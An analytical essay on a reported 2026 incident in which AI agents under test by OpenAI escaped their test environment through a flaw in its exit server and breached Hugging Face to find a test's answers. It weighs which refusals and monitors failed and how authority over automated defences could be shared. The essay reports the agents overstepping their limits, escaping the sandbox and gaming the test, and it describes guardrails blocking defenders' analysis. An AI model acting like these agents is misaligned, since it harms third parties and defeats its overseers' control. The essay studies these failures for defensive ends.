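In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's staff faced an AI attacker that they couldn't switch off and at first couldn't identify. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that earlier attackers had used AI for separate tasks, such as writing phishing emails, but in this attack AI carried out the entire intrusion.

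Refusals could have stopped the attack at several points.

| Where | What it could have refused | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The AI models | Hacking tasks | OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test |
| Monitoring around the models | Risky steps | OpenAI had switched off automatic blocking |
| The test environment's exit | Everything except software downloads | The agents exploited an unknown flaw in the exit |
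| Hugging Face's data processing | Code hidden in a dataset | The code ran |
| Hugging Face's servers | Stolen passwords and keys | The servers accepted them until staff revoked them |

OpenAI had deliberately removed the first two safeguards to measure what the models could do. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as saying the models ran with "reduced cyber refusals". Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models also lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement after the event, and detection helps only if a person or system then stops the agents.

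The exit from the test environment was an internal server that fetched software packages and was supposed to let nothing else through, so it was close to a gatekeeper that can only refuse. The agents took control of it through a previously unknown flaw. Ligatti and colleagues had listed this kind of takeover among the ways a monitor can fail. A verified server might have withstood the attack.

OpenAI concludes that security controls need to be independent. In this test, the decision to measure the models' full abilities had weakened two safeguards at once, so security depended mostly on the exit.

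On the other side, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software to run its own code on one of the company's machines. Software that refused to run any code from a dataset would have closed this route, whoever's AI was attacking. Hugging Face has since fixed both weaknesses. The attacking AI agents also used credentials they had found exposed elsewhere, so they might have got in another way.

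Once the intruder was inside, staff had to act to stop it. They revoked the stolen credentials, removed the intruder from several groups of servers and rebuilt the machines it had compromised. The power to refuse and the power to act can depend closely on each other. For example, a server goes back to refusing the thief only after somebody revokes the stolen credential.

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) says the intrusion lasted about four days. The agents explored for two days, were quiet for one, and did most of the damage on the last. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI found that the agents had completed much of the work within 13 hours. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own before OpenAI contacted it.

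Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time between the first alarm and containment. The company's detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, picked up the attack, and much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that the July alarm took longer to reach anyone.

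The delay at OpenAI was much longer. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, models in its tests had reached the open internet, and an internal team had noticed. In early July, agents caused an outage of the package server. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A gatekeeper that could suspend a test whenever an agent reached the internet might have ended the episode in May. That power would have been modest, since OpenAI would have lost only some test results.

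Refusals also hindered the defenders. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which would take one person about 142 hours at 30 seconds each. It first tried commercial language models, but their providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours. Help Net Security concludes that an effective defence would have been impossible with the commercial models. Hugging Face's own account supports only the narrower claim that refusals delayed its analysis, since it had already detected the intrusion by then.

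The episode set off an argument about who should have access to capable models without such guardrails. A group of companies led by Nvidia, the chip maker, argued that defenders need open models that they can inspect and adapt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, replied that open models may well help attackers more than defenders in fields where attackers have a strong advantage, and that rigorous testing before release should settle the matter. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models. Such access is a sensible exception to a veto, but a company has to arrange it before an attack.

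Some defenders already have authority to act. Microsoft's security software can disable a user's account or disconnect a computer from the network, without waiting for staff, when it detects an attack with high confidence. In *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, published in the trade magazine CRN, Alspach (2026) points to security experts who want companies to automate more such decisions to keep up with AI attackers. Hugging Face's improved alert, however, still leaves the response to a person. If the next attacker needs 13 minutes instead of 13 hours, an alert that takes ten minutes will leave that person only three minutes to respond.

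### Who would hold the authority

Hugging Face needed authority only over its own machines. It could revoke its own credentials and rebuild its own servers, and a mistake would mainly have hurt the company and its customers. The FBI's malware removals went further because they changed other people's computers, but a court had approved the exact command. An active shield for a whole society would have to act on anyone's property, often within seconds and sometimes in other countries.

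Even some supporters of strong defences might hesitate over what this requires. Dynomight's guardian controls all weapons systems, watches the world's living things, and can release a virus to counter a plague released by a hostile AI. Its owners might order it to prevent anyone else from building a new AI, by whatever means necessary, which would give them power over every university, company and government that works on computers.

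A guardian that attacks "dangerous AI systems" will attack whatever its specification defines as dangerous. A government that controls the definition could therefore abuse the guardian's power without breaking its safety proof. It could add a rival country's research centre, or the software its critics use to organise protests, and the proof checker would confirm that the guardian meets the new specification. Ammann's thesis acknowledges this problem, and part of the programme studies how institutions can keep verified systems accountable and open to challenge.

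Speed makes political control harder. The website Nanotechnology Now raised this objection to active shields when discussing defences that must launch at once. Any delay for verification could be fatal, but a mistaken launch could kill millions and start a war. Letting a computer handle both verification and launch saves time but adds the dangers of computer error and malevolent intent. The grid's timing budget poses the same problem, but a gatekeeper's mistaken action would have far worse consequences here.

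A standing power also has to remain under trustworthy control for as long as it exists. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody seizes or abuses it, the chance over fifty years is about 39 per cent. The chance of a successful attack on an undefended society accumulates in the same way, so a long period alone doesn't favour either side. Whether people could recover from the failure matters more. After most cyberattacks they can rebuild and improve their defences, but a guardian that controls every weapon may leave nobody able to remove it.

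A global guardian is therefore hard to justify unless society would probably not survive the first major attack to learn from it. Yudkowsky believes that society probably wouldn't, but he also believes that nobody knows how to build a guardian safely. Someone who accepts only the first claim has a reason to take the political risk of a global guardian. For attacks that a society can survive, many narrow powers over particular systems seem clearly better, even though some attacks will fall outside all of them.

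Another possibility is to divide the authority. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter subtitled "Multipolar Active Shields", discusses a later version of Drexler's idea, meant for a world with many centres of power. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and a shield acts only when at least three of them agree. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.1 per cent. If each organisation independently fails to respond in 20 per cent of real emergencies, at least three will respond in about 94 per cent of them.

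| Approval needed | Chance of abuse | Fails to act in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 20% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 6% |
| All five | less than 0.0001% | 67% |

Requiring approval from three of five holders makes both abuse and a failure to defend the society less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five almost rules out abuse but usually leaves the society undefended. The figures assume that the five decide separately and in time. If they all rely on the same AI model to judge whether an attack is real, deceiving that model can produce all five approvals.
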